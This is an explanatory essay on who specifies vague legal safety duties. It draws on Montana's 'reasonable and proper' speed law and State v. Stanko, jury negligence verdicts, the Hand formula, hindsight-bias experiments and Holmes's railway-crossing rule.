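# Who decides what a vague safety duty requires: judges, juries or regulators

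## What an undefined safety duty is and what specifying it means

An undefined safety duty is a legal duty, stated in general words, to protect other people from harm. A typical one requires "reasonable care" or forbids "unreasonable risk" without listing the required acts. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers owe such duties, and since 2024 American legislators have proposed them for the companies that train the most capable AI models. A car maker that must take reasonable care cannot tell from that phrase whether it has to fit a second brake line. Specifying the duty means deciding which actions it requires, either for one case or for all cases.

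### Rules and standards

Undefined safety duties are standards. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed, for example, is a standard because somebody judges the speed later in light of the road, the weather and the traffic. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the legislature fixes the required conduct in advance, and drivers can check their compliance on the speedometer.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and courts give a standard its content afterwards, so choosing between them is partly a choice about when to work out what the law requires. Kaplow treated the level of detail as a separate question. A rule can set one speed limit for every road, or it can list speeds by vehicle weight, gradient and weather. People who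 praise standards for their flexibility sometimes only want more detail, which a longer rule could provide.

Legislators leave duties open for several reasons. They cannot foresee every case. For example, a legislature of the 1950s could not have listed what safe driving would require of a sports car built in 1996. They also disagree, and members who would never settle on a numerical limit can all vote for "reasonable". And they fear evasion, since a firm forbidden ten practices can adopt an eleventh that is just as dangerous. The reason should affect how the duty is later specified. Legislators who lacked knowledge have reason to want a specifier who learns over time, but those who could not agree have handed a political choice to someone else, who may be unelected.

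### Who, when and for whom

Arguments about who should decide usually mix three questions: who decides, whether they do so before or after harm, and whether the decision binds only the parties or everyone. The answer to one does not settle the others. An agency that publishes a regulation decides before harm and for everyone, but the same agency can also fine one company after an accident. An inspector who orders one factory to fit a guard on one machine decides before harm and for that factory alone. A judge normally rules after the harm, yet the ruling may bind later defendants. So moving a lawsuit from a jury to a judge would not address the objection that jury verdicts come too late.

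Duties also differ in where they come from. English and American judges developed negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, case by case. It applies to a trucking firm or a software company whether or not a legislature has ever considered the industry. The injured person enforces it by suing for damages and must prove both the injury and the carelessness. A legislature that writes a safety duty into a statute can choose who enforces it, such as the police, a state attorney general or a specialised agency, and can let or bar injured people from suing under the statute. It can also authorise fines, court orders or jail for conduct that has not yet hurt anyone.

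Trials in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States separate questions of law from questions of fact. The judge answers questions of law, such as what the words of a duty mean. An appeal court examines those answers afresh, and its own answer can bind later cases. A jury, or a trial judge sitting without one, answers questions of fact, such as how fast the defendant was driving, and those answers bind only the parties. Whether that speed was reasonable is harder to classify, because it is a judgment on conduct more than a finding about events. American courts mostly treat it as a question for the jury, so the decision specifies the duty only for the two sides in the case. If a court instead treats it as a question of law, the answer can specify the duty for everyone in the state.

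### Montana's speed law

For a few years in the 1990s, Montana regulated daytime highway speed with a pure standard. The state called it the "basic rule", although it was a standard, and it dated from 1955. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1995) required drivers to travel "at a rate of speed no greater than is reasonable and proper" under the conditions, taking into account traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. Congress had pressed a numerical limit on every state since 1974. When it repealed that limit in late 1995, only the 1955 wording governed daytime speed, although numerical limits still applied at night. Motorists knew the law as "reasonable and prudent", and some took it as permission to drive as fast as they liked. Al Goke, who ran the state's Traffic Safety Bureau, said in Deseret News' *Sky no longer the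 limit on Montanabahn* that people came to Montana to find out how fast their cars would go.

Rudy Stanko was one of the drivers on those roads. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *State v. Stanko* (1998), a highway patrol officer followed his new Camaro for about eight miles along Highway 200 at around eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, and clocked it at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and nearly empty, but it was narrow, with hills, curves, no shoulders and an occasional frost heave. The officer ticketed Stanko because he thought 85 was unsafe there. He criticised nothing else about the driving and offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

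A jury in the local Justice Court convicted Stanko. He appealed to the District Court, which tried the whole case afresh (a de novo trial), and a second jury also convicted him. The two juries had specified the duty for that car on that stretch of road, but other drivers could learn little from the verdicts, which bound no one else and did not name the speed at which Stanko would have been safe from conviction.

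Montana Supreme Court justices tried to get the state's attorney general, Joseph Mazurek, to say at what speed a driver broke the law. He told them that about 190 officers patrolled the roads and that none had guidelines setting that speed. One justice described a new car on a clear, dry interstate with little traffic and asked what speed would certainly be lawful. Mazurek answered that it depended. When pressed, he conceded that a driver could not know, but added that the statute offered plenty of guidance.

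On December 23, 1998, the court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. Justice Terry Trieweiler's majority opinion relied on the due process clause of the Montana Constitution, which bars the state from punishing people without fair legal process. First, a law must give fair notice, so that a person of ordinary intelligence can tell beforehand that the conduct is forbidden. Second, to prevent arbitrary enforcement, a legislature must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance that they do not each apply a private view of how fast is too fast. Montana's legislature had listed the relevant conditions without indicating how to weigh them.

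Trieweiler added that working out a reasonable speed on such a road requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up signs. The calculation is not hard, and it may well have gone against Stanko. A car at 85 miles an hour covers about 125 feet a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road will travel about 530 feet before stopping. The majority cited an unobstructed view of "at least 249 to 374 feet". But hardly anyone does this calculation while driving, and the majority would not let a criminal conviction depend on it.

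The dissenters thought Stanko's vagueness challenge clearly failed. Justice Jim Regnier, joined by Justice Karla Gray, relied on the officer's testimony that a car at that speed could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. He reasoned that the statute clearly covered Stanko's driving, so Stanko could not complain that it might be unclear as applied to someone else. Chief Justice J. A. Turnage observed that Montanans had apparently understood the provision for forty-three years. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a national numerical limit had also applied for about half of those years.

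### What fair notice requires

A statute can still use general words after *Stanko*, as a decision issued the next day shows. Police had twice caught Stanko on another highway later in 1996, driving over the crests of hills at 117 and 121 miles an hour, and a jury had convicted him of reckless driving. In this second *State v. Stanko* (1998), the court upheld the convictions under a statute that forbade driving in "willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property", words no more exact than "reasonable and proper". Stanko argued that the two officers disagreed about the speed at which they would charge a driver with recklessness, but the justices said they did not. One officer had testified that speeds above 110 would warrant a reckless driving ticket, the other that speeds nearing 120 would be unreasonable.

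The cases differ in several ways. Stanko challenged the reckless driving law only as it applied to him, whereas he had challenged the speed law on its face, as invalid for everybody. The officers charged him with reckless driving for his speed together with a blind hill and a narrow road. The prosecution also had to prove a conscious disregard for others, which a driver can know about himself. On this view, fair notice allows some doubt at the margins, but a person must be able to recognise the core of what the law forbids, and enforcers must have more to go on than their own opinion.

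The first ruling also shows that an answer to a question of law can apply to people outside the case. A week later, in *State v. Leuchtman*, the Montana Supreme Court held that the state could not convict another driver for speed alone under the same provision, and saw no need to consider whether the wording had been unclear in that driver's circumstances. The ruling protected every motorist in Montana from that charge, whereas the two jury verdicts had bound only Stanko and the state.

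After the ruling, the legislature specified the duty. It had rejected a speed limit bill in 1997, when Montana had 265 road deaths, the most since the early 1980s, though one year's deaths cannot show what effect the duty's wording had. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1999) set a limit of 75 miles an hour on most interstates and, on other public highways, 70 by day and 65 by night. Trieweiler later told Montana Public Radio, in *'I can't drive 55.' Why Montana's speed limits keep increasing* (2023), that the point of the decision was to leave the choice to the legislature rather than to officers deciding car by car. The current *Speed restrictions* still requires a "reasonable and prudent" speed beneath the numerical maximum, so a driver can break the law by driving 60 in fog.

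### Why the penalty matters

The *Stanko* majority borrowed much of its reasoning from federal cases on vague laws, which test some laws more strictly than others. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), about an Illinois village that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The justices said the Constitution tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, because the consequences of imprecision are less severe. It also tolerates more in economic regulation, since businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly also makes a vague law easier to uphold. Courts apply the strictest test to laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech. The village's fines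 were only $10 to $500, but it conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the Court upheld it even under a relatively strict test. The justices noted that the village could still adopt regulations to narrow the unclear parts, so a regulator's later specification can help a vague duty survive.

Another reason to treat damages differently from punishment is that when a careless driver has injured someone, the loss already exists, and either the driver or the victim must bear it. Any doubt about where reasonable care ended has to count against one of them. In a prosecution for speed alone, nobody has lost anything, and the state could have removed the doubt by posting a numerical speed limit. American courts have accordingly let juries apply "reasonable care" in damages suits for well over a century without holding the phrase void.

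Even criminal laws can use words of degree. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that depended on whether an earlier crime involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The problem was that judges had to imagine an "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate its danger, without looking at what the offender had done. The Court left alone the many laws that require judging the risk of actual conduct on a particular occasion, and it repeated this in *Welch v. United States* (2016). Montana's speed law, which applied to actual driving on an actual road, looks much more like those laws. A federal court might well have upheld it, and *Stanko* binds no court outside Montana because it rests on a state constitution.

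The distinction between civil and criminal penalties in vagueness law is unsettled. *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) concerned deportation, which is formally civil, but four justices applied the strictest vagueness test because the consequence is so severe, as UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis* of the case recounts. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote for the result, questioned whether civil laws should get a gentler test at all, given how heavy civil penalties have become. Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process* reproduces part of his argument. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), doubted that the Constitution originally allowed judges to strike down laws for vagueness. For now, a safety duty backed by civil penalties gets the easier test both because it applies to companies and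 because the penalties are civil. If Gorsuch's view prevailed, a statute with very large fines could lose the easier test.

### The possible specifiers

Stanko had to specify the duty before anyone else did, by choosing a speed. Likewise, a company under an undefined duty decides every day what reasonable care means for its own products, and nobody revisits most of these decisions because no accident or inspection follows. If someone is hurt and sues, an American jury will usually judge the decision, but its verdict binds only the parties to that case. A judge can take the question away from the jury when the answer is clear enough, or set a legal rule that governs later cases.

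A regulator can issue binding rules or guidance in advance, and can also bring cases one at a time. Montana's police could bring cases but never issued rules or guidance, which was much of the problem there. Private standards bodies, where engineers and companies write technical standards together, can specify a duty for a whole industry before harm occurs, but their standards bind nobody until a contract, a court or a legislature gives them legal effect.

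## How an American jury decides what care required

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided whether Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, had taken reasonable care. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

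### From the untaken precaution to the verdict

To win, K.G.M. had to prove that the companies owed her a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach injured her. A judge decides whether a duty exists, but the jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it, and therefore what "reasonable care" required.

A claimant usually argues breach by naming an untaken precaution, a step that a careful defendant would have taken. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) cites the law professor Mark Grady's observation that every part of the claim depends on how the lawyer picks that step. The choice determines whose costs the jury hears about, how much risk the step would have removed, and whether it would have prevented this injury. K.G.M.'s lawyers had less freedom than most because a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields platforms from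 liability for what their users post. They therefore attacked the design of the apps, including infinite scroll and autoplay. In effect, the untaken precaution was an app without those features, at least for children. The defendants objected many times during the five-week trial that the evidence was straying into content.

Jurors rarely know what a precaution costs or how many injuries it prevents, so each side hires experts to tell them. Experts also testify about causation, which Meta disputed here. It argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

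Once the evidence is in, the judge explains the law to the jury. On breach, according to *Demystifying the Enigma* (2022), an article on the reasonable person standard, the judge tells jurors only to decide whether the defendant was less careful than a reasonably prudent person would have been in the circumstances. Courts leave the question this open on purpose. Jaeger quotes the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, which reasons in its summary of negligence law that several minds are better than one and that a jury brings the "insight and values of the community" rather than a judge's professional knowledge.

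The K.G.M. jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and it held Meta 70 per cent responsible. A jury need not explain its verdict. What is known of this jury's thinking comes from two jurors who spoke to reporters in the corridor, and their remarks have no legal effect. In KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the foreman says that they stuck to the law as the court presented it to them, and another juror says that they wanted the companies "to feel it".

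### Why the verdict sets no rule

A designer at a rival company could learn little from the verdict. The jurors did not have to say whether autoplay alone would have been careless, whether a time limit would have fixed the problem, or at what age the danger ended. Their verdict, like those against Stanko in Montana, bound only the parties. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to set it aside or order a new trial, but her ruling did not make it a precedent for later cases. Another jury could hear the same evidence and clear both companies. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too.

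In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), 26 Stanford undergraduates were each given the same mock trial, a half-hour recording with slides, in which a bakery sued the city of Duluth over a flood. Fifteen held the city liable and eleven did not, although all had the same evidence and instructions. If the public divided in the same proportion, a jury of twelve drawn at random would start with a majority for the bakery about 60 per cent of the time, a majority for the city about 20 per cent of the time, and a tie otherwise. Deliberation would move some jurors, but the result would still depend partly on who served on the jury.

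Courts that face thousands of similar suits try to make use of this uncertainty by selecting a few test cases, called bellwethers, so that both sides can see how juries react and settle the rest. After K.G.M.'s trial, the verdicts stopped. The next claimant, a Florida teenager, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without payment days before jury selection, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Florida teen drops addiction case against Meta ahead of second 'bellwether' trial*. In the autumn, two more teenagers settled with all four companies. Snap was the last to settle, after jury selection had begun. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reported that thousands of suits by individuals, school districts and governments were pending.

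So far, negotiation has changed the apps more visibly than any verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The jury in K.G.M.'s case could only award her money. Its verdict, and a New Mexico jury's order the day before that Meta pay $375 million, probably strengthened the states' bargaining position. But it was the attorneys general who obtained the design changes, and they could negotiate for all their residents.

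One advantage of a jury's decision is that it binds few people. A jury that misjudges a new technology does an injustice to the parties in one case, whereas a regulator's mistaken rule applies to the whole industry until somebody amends it. The disadvantage is that firms have to guess what the next jury will think.

### When the whole industry does the same

American courts let the jury hear evidence of industry custom but do not treat it as decisive. In the standard teaching case, *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) recounted how two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were bound from Norfolk, Virginia, for New York in March 1928, each towing three coal barges. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next morning, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey. The barges leaked and their pumps failed, so their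 owner shared the blame. But the trial judge also faulted the tugs, because with radio receivers they would have heard the storm warnings in time to take shelter.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit considered tugs that had no working radios. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. The others relied on sets that crew members had bought for themselves, and the private sets on these tugs were not working. In a passage that Whitney reprints for students in *Economics 319*, Judge Hand wrote that a suitable receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection to the barges. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. Lawyers and judges still quote his conclusion that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

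American courts try shipping cases like this one without a jury, so judges decided that the industry's practice was inadequate. In an ordinary negligence suit, jurors have the same freedom to reject an industry's usual practice, and much of the case for juries rests on it. Jurors usually serve on a single case and don't depend on the industry for a career or future cooperation, so they can conclude that every firm in it was careless. Medicine is the main exception, because in most states professional custom largely determines what a doctor must do. The drawback for a conscientious firm is that matching the best practice of its day improves its chances before a jury but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

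### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand set out when omitting a precaution is careless. The case concerned the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour at a Manhattan pier in January 1944. Two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines badly. It broke loose with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee employed to look after it had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The tug's side argued that the barge's owner should therefore bear part of the loss.

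Hand went through about a century of decisions on absent bargees and found "no general rule" in them. He thought none was possible, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with place and weather: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it will cause if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Economists and lawyers call this the Hand formula.

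Hand put no numbers into his formula, and his ruling was narrow. He held that, with barges constantly moving in a crowded wartime harbour, the barge's owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night and said custom might settle the question. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

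A precaution rarely removes a risk altogether, so the formula works properly only if P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident. Suppose a precaution costing $2 million a year cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident to a fifth of what it was.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without the precaution | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly chance with it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
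| Expected yearly loss without it | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss avoided (PL) | $0.8 million | $8 million |
| Cost of the precaution (B) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Is it negligent to omit it? | No | Yes |

The two columns use the same costs for the accident and the precaution and differ only in the probability of an accident. The answer changes when the yearly chance of an accident without the precaution passes 1 in 400. The company cannot tell from experience which side of that line it is on, because twenty years without an accident would be 98 per cent likely at the lower risk and still 82 per cent likely at the higher one. Two competent experts could look at the same clean record and put the risk in different columns, and the jury would have to choose between them.

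Occasionally the parties have figures. Jaeger describes a case in which a company sued its bank over forged cheques, arguing that the bank should have examined the signature on every cheque instead of a small random sample. Examining them all would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any more forgeries, so the bank won. Usually nobody supplies such numbers, and in 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that juries would have to estimate the quantities by intuition for a long time to come. Judges do not normally read the formula to juries, although the American Law Institute's 2010 summary makes the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it the primary factors in reasonable care. Some scholars believe that jurors balance these factors instinctively. Others, such as the law professor Steven Hetcher, think the formula has had almost no influence on the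 many verdicts that make up American negligence law.

### Judging a risk after it has happened

The jury has to judge how likely the accident looked beforehand, already knowing that it happened. People who know the outcome tend to overestimate the earlier probability, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The Duluth students were one of three groups, 76 people in all, that Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment was designed to compare.

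A second group, of 25, considered the question before any flood. They heard a city committee debate whether to employ someone through the winter to raise a new drawbridge if ice or debris blocked the river. Actors read almost the same testimony as in the trial, and the instructions amounted to the Hand formula with figures filled in. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the city should hire one if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent. Six of the 25, or 24 per cent, said that it should. In the trial version, the city had not hired an operator and the river had flooded in the bridge's first winter. In that version, 58 per cent held the city negligent, although about three quarters of the 25 would have made the same choice as the city.

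The judge warned the remaining 25 students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The city's lawyer urged the same. Fourteen of them, 56 per cent, still found against the city, though with groups this small the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. More recently, Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reported promising results from an instruction designed to reduce hindsight bias.

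Kamin and Rachlinski gave several reasons to be cautious about their results. They tested students individually, whereas real jurors are drawn from a broader group and deliberate together. They also left out the usual instruction that the claimant bears the burden of proof, which may have made the trial group harsher. Setting a budget and assigning blame at a trial may be different tasks. The budget group may also have been mistaken, since people may underestimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet.

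Some of the shift may have been sound reasoning. The most common estimates of the yearly chance of a flood were 5 per cent, which 14 participants gave, and 15 per cent, which 11 gave. Someone who thought these equally likely to be right would put the chance at 10 per cent, exactly at the threshold for liability. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true chance is 15 per cent as if it is 5 per cent, so after such a flood that person should favour 15 per cent by three to one. This raises the overall estimate to 12.5 per cent and makes the city liable. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues along these lines that courts should consider when an outcome is real evidence of how risky the conduct was. The judge in the Duluth case had ruled this out by telling jurors to use only what the city could have known when it decided. But an accident can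 also prompt people to ask whether the city should have known more, and the law allows that question.

A juror may also skip estimating the risk altogether. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that whoever caused an accident must have been careless. The Duluth figures are consistent with either. Students who held the city liable put the chance of a flood at about 18 per cent on average, close to the 16 per cent or so given by those who would have hired the operator in advance. The students who held the city liable may have decided it was to blame and then picked a number above 10 per cent to match.

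Judges also seem prone to hindsight bias. In 2001 Rachlinski and two colleagues published a test of 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials in the federal courts. The judges read about a lawsuit, were told one of several possible outcomes of the appeal, and then had to say which outcome had been most likely. They tended to choose the one they had been told. The judges resisted two other common errors of judgment somewhat better than laypeople do, but not hindsight bias. That test did not involve negligence, but *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges assessed negligence in a criminal case. Knowing the outcome biased them too, although the article describes the earlier evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent.

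Hindsight bias is a weak reason to prefer a judge to a jury. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, made a similar criticism of research by Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi, who had concluded from mock trials that juries make poor risk managers. Hindsight bias is a better reason to specify some duties before anyone gets hurt, when no decision-maker knows the outcome.

### Firms that wrote down the trade-off

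A company that applies the Hand formula will estimate the risk, price the precaution and keep a record of both. That record can be ruinous in front of a jury. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over severe burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the cost of burn injuries. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether this was an isolated case by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident in which the manufacturer either had or had not carried out a risk analysis.

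Mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had done the analysis, even when it was done well. *Corporate Risk Analysis* also reports that a company received a larger penalty if it valued a human life at the higher figure favoured by government agencies, even though using that figure made it readier to spend money on safety. Viscusi suspected that the jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for their awards. In a later pair of experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi again found that mock jurors punished firms for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the award varied with how the analysis was presented in court.

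If real juries behave this way, lawyers have reason to advise firms not to write down their safety reasoning, and firms that don't will probably reason worse. That is a serious defect in a system meant to reward cost-benefit analysis. But the experiments concerned punishment, and a firm can lose a negligence suit without being punished. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the results unsurprising after the public fury over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had decided on cost-benefit grounds not to make safer with an $11 change. Jurors may object to a company that knew its product would burn people, saved the money, and left strangers to bear the risk, rather than to the arithmetic itself. If so, the analysis counts against the firm because it shows that the firm knew of the danger, which has long been a ground for punishment.

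### What jurors take "reasonable" to mean

This disagreement is partly philosophical. On the economic reading of negligence, a precaution is required if it saves more than it costs, whoever gains and whoever pays, so a company need not spend $500 to spare someone else a $499 loss. Followers of Immanuel Kant believe that people are free and equal and may not be used as means to others' ends. They therefore think it wrong to impose a significant risk on people who have not agreed to it, and they give little weight to the expense of avoiding that risk, or none in the strictest versions of the view.

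Jaeger tested which of these is closer to how laypeople judge, in five experiments with 1,046 participants. They read simple negligence cases that described the burden, the probability and the loss in plain language. The defendant was a person or a company, and the harm was injury or property damage. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution would have cost less than the loss it would have avoided, as the Hand formula predicts. But the size of the risk also affected their judgments separately, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and probability had more influence than severity. The pattern held even when Jaeger told them exactly what a cost-benefit analysis would have recommended. Because the written cases were short and supplied every number, the results show more about how people reason about negligence in simplified conditions than about how real trials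 come out.

These results don't settle whether jurors would be lenient towards a company that imposes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous loss, as in the worked example. They might be if they care more about probability than severity, but Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* suggests otherwise. In its experiments, also with almost 500 jury-eligible people, participants made particularly large mistakes when applying negligence rules to accidents of low probability and large loss. A sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk and were less inclined to expect zero risk. Judges may therefore have an advantage in cases where a single accident would be catastrophic, although hindsight also affects them.

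The legal scholar Kevin Tobia has asked whether people think of "reasonable" as what is usual or as what is good. The experiments in his 2018 article indicate that they mean a mixture of the two. If people believe that most factories inspect a machine once a month but that weekly inspection would be ideal, they will probably put the reasonable interval somewhere in between. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) concludes that the evidence counts against the idea that jurors instinctively weigh costs and benefits, and equally against the idea that they hold everyone to a demanding moral ideal.

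This matters for the independence juries are supposed to have. Hand was willing to condemn a whole industry's practice. But if ordinary people judge care partly by what is usual, an industry's careless habits will lower what jurors expect of it, unless the claimant's lawyers can show them how much better the practice could have been. Jurors still ask for more than the usual, so defendants who follow custom get less protection than they would under a rule that following custom is enough.

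Companies could plan around such tendencies if they knew them in advance. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes asking AI language models, which could simulate the judgments of many laypeople at a fraction of the cost of a survey. Judges could check their intuitions against the answers, and litigants with little money could test an argument before trial. A firm might use the same method to estimate whether the public would think a precaution necessary, but the estimate would not bind a court.

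### How often judges and juries agree

The experiments expose errors by isolating one influence at a time, but they cannot show how often those errors change who wins. To study real trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked trial judges in the 1950s to report their juries' verdicts and how they would have decided the same cases alone. Judge and jury agreed in about 78 per cent of some 3,500 criminal trials and in a similar share of civil ones. When they disagreed in civil cases, juries favoured the injured person only slightly more often than judges did. About fifty years later, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study with a smaller set of criminal trials and found essentially the same rate of agreement.

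Those figures are evidence against the view that juries are erratic, at least in deciding who should win. They are less reassuring about undefined duties, because much of the agreement comes from cases in which the evidence clearly favors one side. Kalven and Zeisel found disagreement concentrated in the close cases, where what reasonable care required is most in doubt. A survey of this kind would also count a case as agreement if the judge and jury made the same mistake, as they can when both learn of the flood before they estimate its probability.

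## How judges decide it, with and without a jury

Judges and juries would pick the same winner in most cases, so the argument for judges has to rest on their ability to give reasons and to turn the answer in one case into a rule that people outside it can follow. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Boston lawyer, expected in *The Common Law* (1881) that judges would make more and more of these rules, until fixed rules had replaced much of what juries decided. He later tried out the idea himself on the U.S. Supreme Court.

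### Holmes's prediction

Holmes began with fairness. Someone who has to pay damages is supposed to have broken a law they could have known, but nobody can know in advance what a jury will think prudent. He therefore thought the general duty of care should keep giving way to duties to take specific precautions in specific circumstances. Lawmakers had long written such rules. Under King Alfred's ninth-century laws, a man whose spear injured someone who ran onto it was liable if he carried the point three fingers higher than the butt, but not if he carried it level.

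Judges could work out the standard of care by watching verdicts. Holmes discussed an English suit, *Crafton v. Metropolitan Railway*, by a passenger who slipped on station stairs whose brass edging had been worn smooth by years of footsteps. A builder testified that the stairs were unsafe and the jury found for the passenger, but the court set the verdict aside. Formally, the judges ruled only that there was no evidence of negligence, but in effect they decided that a railway with stairs like those had done enough. If such a case came up often, Holmes thought, juries would either settle into a pattern, which a judge could adopt as law, or keep reaching different verdicts, in which case the judge would have to choose. On this view, a judge who leaves the standard of care to a jury can still set it himself later.

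Holmes allowed exceptions where practice changes quickly, as in some kinds of medical treatment, because a fixed rule would soon be out of date. In the last lines of the lecture, he also conceded that many negligence cases recur too rarely for a judge to learn from them, and are so complex that courts gladly leave the matter "in a lump" to the jury. This concession covers most accidents involving a new technology.

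### Stop, get out and look

Railway crossings were a favourable test of the theory, because the same accident kept happening and the facts were few. *Baltimore & Ohio R.R. v. Goodman*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1927, arose when a train travelling at least sixty miles an hour killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a crossing he knew well. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour about forty feet from the crossing, but a railway building hid the line from him until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. A jury found for his widow, and the court of appeals upheld the verdict.

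Holmes wrote the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that reversed it. He said that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though he will seldom have to do more than stop and look. Holmes accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires, but wrote that a clear standard should be "laid down once for all by the Courts". He cited no evidence that drivers ever got out at crossings, or that doing so would help them.

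Less than seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court had to apply the rule to John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. Four tracks crossed the street, and a string of boxcars on the first blocked his view to the north. He stopped, looked, listened, heard neither bell nor whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him on the second track. The trial judge, following *Goodman*, directed a verdict for the railway instead of letting the jury decide.

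Justice Benjamin Cardozo worked out what obeying *Goodman* would have required of Pokora. Only eight feet separated the first track from the second, locomotives and boxcars overhung the rails, and Pokora sat several feet behind the front of his truck. By the time he could see past the boxcars, the truck might already have been in the path of the train. To look on foot, he would have had to leave the truck either on the first track, where an engine might push the boxcars into it, or back near the kerb. If he left it near the kerb, whatever he saw would have been useless by the time he walked back, since a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds. Getting out to look was usually futile, sometimes dangerous, and rare. Cardozo thought judges should be especially careful about imposing a standard that has not grown out of what people ordinarily do. They could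 call conduct negligent as a matter of law only if no reasonable person could disagree. He sent Pokora's case back for a jury.

Cardozo still thought *Goodman* was rightly decided, because Goodman could plainly have seen the train for eighteen feet and failed to look. At his speed, he covered that distance in a little over two seconds. The advice about getting out was unnecessary to the result.

*Pokora* counts less against Holmes's theory than it seems to, because Holmes had not followed the theory in *Goodman*. He thought judges should learn from many verdicts before stating a rule, but there he announced a precaution that no run of verdicts had produced. The state courts are a better test, and decades of experience with crossing accidents, which were simple and frequent, did not lead them to one rule. Pennsylvania's judges required every driver to stop, however clear the view, while judges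 in most states let the duty to stop depend on the circumstances, usually as a jury saw them.

The legal website Go Syfert counts 536 citations of *Goodman*, only seven of them in the last 25 years. Part of the reason for the decline is probably *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), which ended the federal courts' power to make their own general accident law and left such questions to the states.

### A compulsory eye test

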